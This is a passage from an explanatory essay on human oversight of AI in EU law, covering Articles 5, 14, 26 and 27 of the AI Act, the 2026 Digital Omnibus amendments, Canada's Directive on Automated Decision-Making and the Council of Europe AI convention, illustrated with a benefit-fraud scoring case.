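| Interpret the output correctly | He knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of fraud |
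| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | He calls off the check on a woman whose nephew paid her rent while she was in hospital |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | He halts a batch of letters after a faulty data transfer |

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the purpose of oversight, because a false match in these settings can cause someone to lose their freedom.

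Article 14 requires more than the expert group's definition of human-on-the-loop, because it says someone must be able to stop a running system. Neither the legislators nor the expert group required a human in every decision cycle.

Of the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, the article covers causal power and knowledge well but barely addresses self-control or intentions. A caseworker can have every ability in the table and still be too tired to use them, or have a manager who rewards him for the money he recovers. The clause on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because it only requires that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency, which may persist even after training.

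### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* fills some of these gaps by placing duties on the deployer. The central duty is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". That last phrase is the claimant's best argument about workload, because five minutes per file may not count as the necessary support. But the article also preserves the agency's freedom to organise its own resources, which the agency will cite in reply. A court or an authority will have to decide how to reconcile the duty with that freedom.

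The agency must follow the developer's instructions and monitor how the system works. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it controls the system's logs, it must keep them for at least six months unless another law sets a different rule. Six months may be too short for a claimant who appeals late, because the agency may be unable to reconstruct her score without the logs.

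The article also specifies who a deployer must report harm to, which the 2019 guidelines left open. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used according to the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the developer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must report a serious incident immediately. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so illegal discrimination can count even if nobody is physically hurt.

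The Digital Omnibus on AI weakened the duty to train staff. The original Article 4 required every developer and deployer to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that organisations now only have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. If the fraud system is high-risk, the caseworker is still better protected than most employees because Article 26 requires overseers to be competent.

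### Uses that no overseer can make lawful

The AI Act aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI (Article 1). Its prohibitions come closest to the human-centric approach, because supervision generally cannot make a banned use lawful. Article 5 prohibits, among other things, AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour, and AI that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

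The ban on manipulation shows how much narrower a legal rule can be than an ethical one. The expert group objected to manipulation in general. Article 5 applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and if the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that sends a lonely subscriber pleas to stay is manipulative in the ordinary sense, but the ban probably does not apply if he loses only an extra month's fee.

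Two of the prohibitions could affect the benefits agency. Social scoring is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the data, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The Commission's 2025 guidance on the prohibitions describes a very similar case, in which a welfare agency estimates the likelihood of fraud from facts with no apparent connection to it, such as the nationality of a person's spouse. Using a claimant's declared income to check her income is clearly different. The hostel rule falls in between, because the agency needs to know where people live to pay housing benefit, but living in a hostel is a poor reason to suspect them of fraud.

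The Act also forbids systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Benefit fraud is a crime in many countries, so an agency that scores people's fraud risk by age, district and family status takes a legal risk. The agency is safer if a caseworker starts from a verifiable fact, such as two inconsistent payslips, and uses the system to help assess it. The Act expressly allows systems to support a human assessment already based on such facts, so even this prohibition depends partly on what a person does.

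Courts can also stop a whole system on human rights grounds. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from several authorities to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The ruling protected people whose files no caseworker had yet opened. The court found that the legislation violated the right to private life, largely because nobody outside the government could adequately check how the system worked.

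### Justifying a system before using it

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of permitted AI systems to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #6* presents this assessment as part of a human-centric approach. The duty covers public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. It also covers companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

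The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things the assessment must contain: the process in which the deployer will use the system; how long and how often it will use it; the groups the system is likely to affect; the specific risks of harm to them; the arrangements for human oversight; and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change.

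The agency would have to consider hostel residents and disabled claimants before it sends the first letter, but it would not have to show that a fraud score is a good idea. Article 27 also does not require the authority to approve the system or the agency to publish its answers. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) question the scope of the assessment in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, arguing that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies.

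Green's proposal would go further. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system.

In the worked example, caseworkers who reviewed every decision created more errors than they corrected. Under Article 27, the agency could truthfully describe its oversight by writing that a trained caseworker reviews every decision, and the authority might see nothing wrong with that. Green's proposal would require the agency to test the arrangement first, which would reveal the 85 additional errors.

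One drawback of the proposal is that testing takes time, and an agency waiting for approval keeps using its old procedure, for which nobody has demanded evidence. The risk score in the American child-protection trial reduced hospital admissions for injuries, so a long delay would have done harm. One answer is to approve a limited trial first, with a comparison group and an end date.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 of the Act sets only a minimum for public bodies, and that member states may demand a more rigorous examination before deployment.

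### What workers and the public may say

Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before subjecting those workers to a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not give workers a right to decide whether the system is used. The caseworker may not be entitled to this information, because the fraud system scores claimants rather than him. He would have a stronger case if the agency also used the system to measure how fast he works.

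Duties to consult staff come from laws other than the AI Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 92*). The Act also lets member states keep or introduce rules that give workers more protection. A country could therefore restore something like the right in the expert group's 2018 draft, which would have let workers help decide how AI operates in their workplace.

Legislators have taken up claimant participation less than any other part of the human-centric approach. The preamble to the Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups in the impact assessment, but Article 27 does not require them to. A panel that helps decide what the agency looks for, as in the human-centric redesign, would exist only if national law required it or the agency chose to set one up.

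### When the rules apply

Negotiators for the EU institutions reached a deal on the law amending the AI Act on 6 May 2026, and member states' representatives confirmed it a week later (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The Council had given its final approval by 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

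The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only once supporting measures were ready. Legislators set fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, 2026). Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Fixed dates give organisations certainty, but they do not guarantee that the technical standards will be finished in time. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. A developer that follows a standard formally recognised by the EU can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. Without a standard, each developer and each authority has to work out for itself what it means for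 people to oversee a system "effectively".

Public bodies have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply if they leave the design largely unchanged. This spares them expensive changes at short notice, but it also gives them a reason not to improve old systems.

### Canada and the Council of Europe

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, combines the two approaches in a simpler way. It is an internal government policy, not a statute, and binds most federal departments. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, it completes a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. The level depends on how seriously a decision affects people's rights, health or finances, and how reversible the effects are. Decisions at the two lower levels can be fully automated, but a human must make the final decision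 at the two higher levels. Departments must also publish the results of the assessment.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties human involvement to the harm that an error could do, which makes more sense than requiring it everywhere. A fraud check that puts a family's home at risk might be at a higher level than one that delays a payment by two days. But the department itself fills in the questionnaire that determines the level, and it has a reason to choose the milder answer. The directive also does not bind the provinces, which run much of Canada's social assistance, and anyone harmed by a breach has to rely on the ordinary courts.

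The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also sign the treaty, which needed five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the organisation's members. States that join must respect human dignity and individual autonomy, ensure adequate transparency and oversight, and provide remedies when AI violates human rights. They have to assess risks before and during use, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. They should also ensure that important questions about AI are publicly discussed.

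These duties cover most of what the expert group wanted and bind the states that ratify the convention, but they are much less specific than the AI Act. A country could satisfy the clause on oversight with detailed rules for caseworkers or with a strong supervisory authority. States can also choose other suitable measures for private companies instead of applying the convention's duties to them directly. A conference of the participating states monitors progress, but there is no new court to hear complaints from individuals, who would have to invoke the national law that implements the convention or another human rights treaty.

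### The benefit-fraud case under EU law

The AI Act helps the claimant only if the fraud system is high-risk, which is likely but open to argument. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The agency could say that its system only chooses which files a caseworker examines. The claimant could answer that the agency runs these checks to reclaim money. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they only prepare a decision. However, the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so it would not cover a system that gives individuals a fraud score.

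Assuming that the system is high-risk and the postponed rules apply, EU law would protect the claimant at several points.

| Stage | Rule | Effect for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of system | Article 5, AI Act | The agency cannot score her on unrelated social data |
| Before first use | Article 27, AI Act | The agency must consider the risks to people like her and plan for complaints |
| While the system runs | Article 14, AI Act | The caseworker can reject her score or stop the system |
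| Decision on a fraud check | Article 26, AI Act | The caseworker must be competent and have authority and support |
| Decision that the score effectively makes | Article 22, GDPR | The agency needs a legal basis with safeguards |
| After a problem | Article 26, AI Act | The agency must suspend a system that presents a risk, and report it |

The interventionist rules matter most for the woman in hospital. An assessment probably would not have predicted that a nephew would pay her rent, but a caseworker who has a telephone and the authority to stop the check can do so. Hostel residents benefit more from the rules on purpose and design, because a good caseworker might cancel each of their checks and the agency would still treat the next resident as a suspect.

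A claimant who asks why the agency looks for overpayments but not underpayments has the weakest position. The score may be accurate, the caseworker attentive and the assessment complete, but EU law gives her no general right to have the agency search for money it owes her. She therefore has to persuade voters, a minister or the agency itself.

### Costs, enforcement and box-ticking

If the caseworker spent fifteen minutes instead of five on each of his eighty daily files, they would take 20 hours, and the agency would need almost three people to do his work. Most of the cost of an impact assessment comes at the start, but a small town pays nearly as much as a national agency. Article 27 reduces the burden by letting deployers reuse earlier assessments in similar cases. But a town that copies a big city's assessment may overlook that half its own claimants are seasonal workers, whose income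 changes every month.

The two kinds of rule also need different enforcers. Article 22 mostly depends on complaints, so a claimant has to know about the score and have the energy to dispute it. Rules that apply before a system runs instead need an authority with enough staff to read what agencies submit. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or, for companies, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if that is higher. These fines do not cover Article 27, so penalties for a missing assessment depend on national law. Each member state also decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies. A fine on the benefits agency would come from the same public budget as the benefits, so an order to suspend the system would be a better sanction.

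Either approach can become a formality. The agency can give its caseworkers a half-day course, list them as overseers and change nothing else. It can also complete the impact assessment in an afternoon, especially since Article 27 requires the EU's AI Office to develop a questionnaire with an automated tool to simplify the task. A standard form helps an agency that wants to do the work properly but does not know where to start, but it also makes it easy for an indifferent agency to give acceptable answers without much thought.

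Authorities would learn more by asking for results. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides, and use patterns of disagreement to improve the system. An authority could go further and require an agency to report how many planted errors its caseworkers corrected and how many right decisions they overturned. It could also ask what the agency changed after completing an impact assessment. If a hundred agencies submit assessments and none has altered a threshold, removed a variable or abandoned a system, the authority has good reason to visit a few of them.
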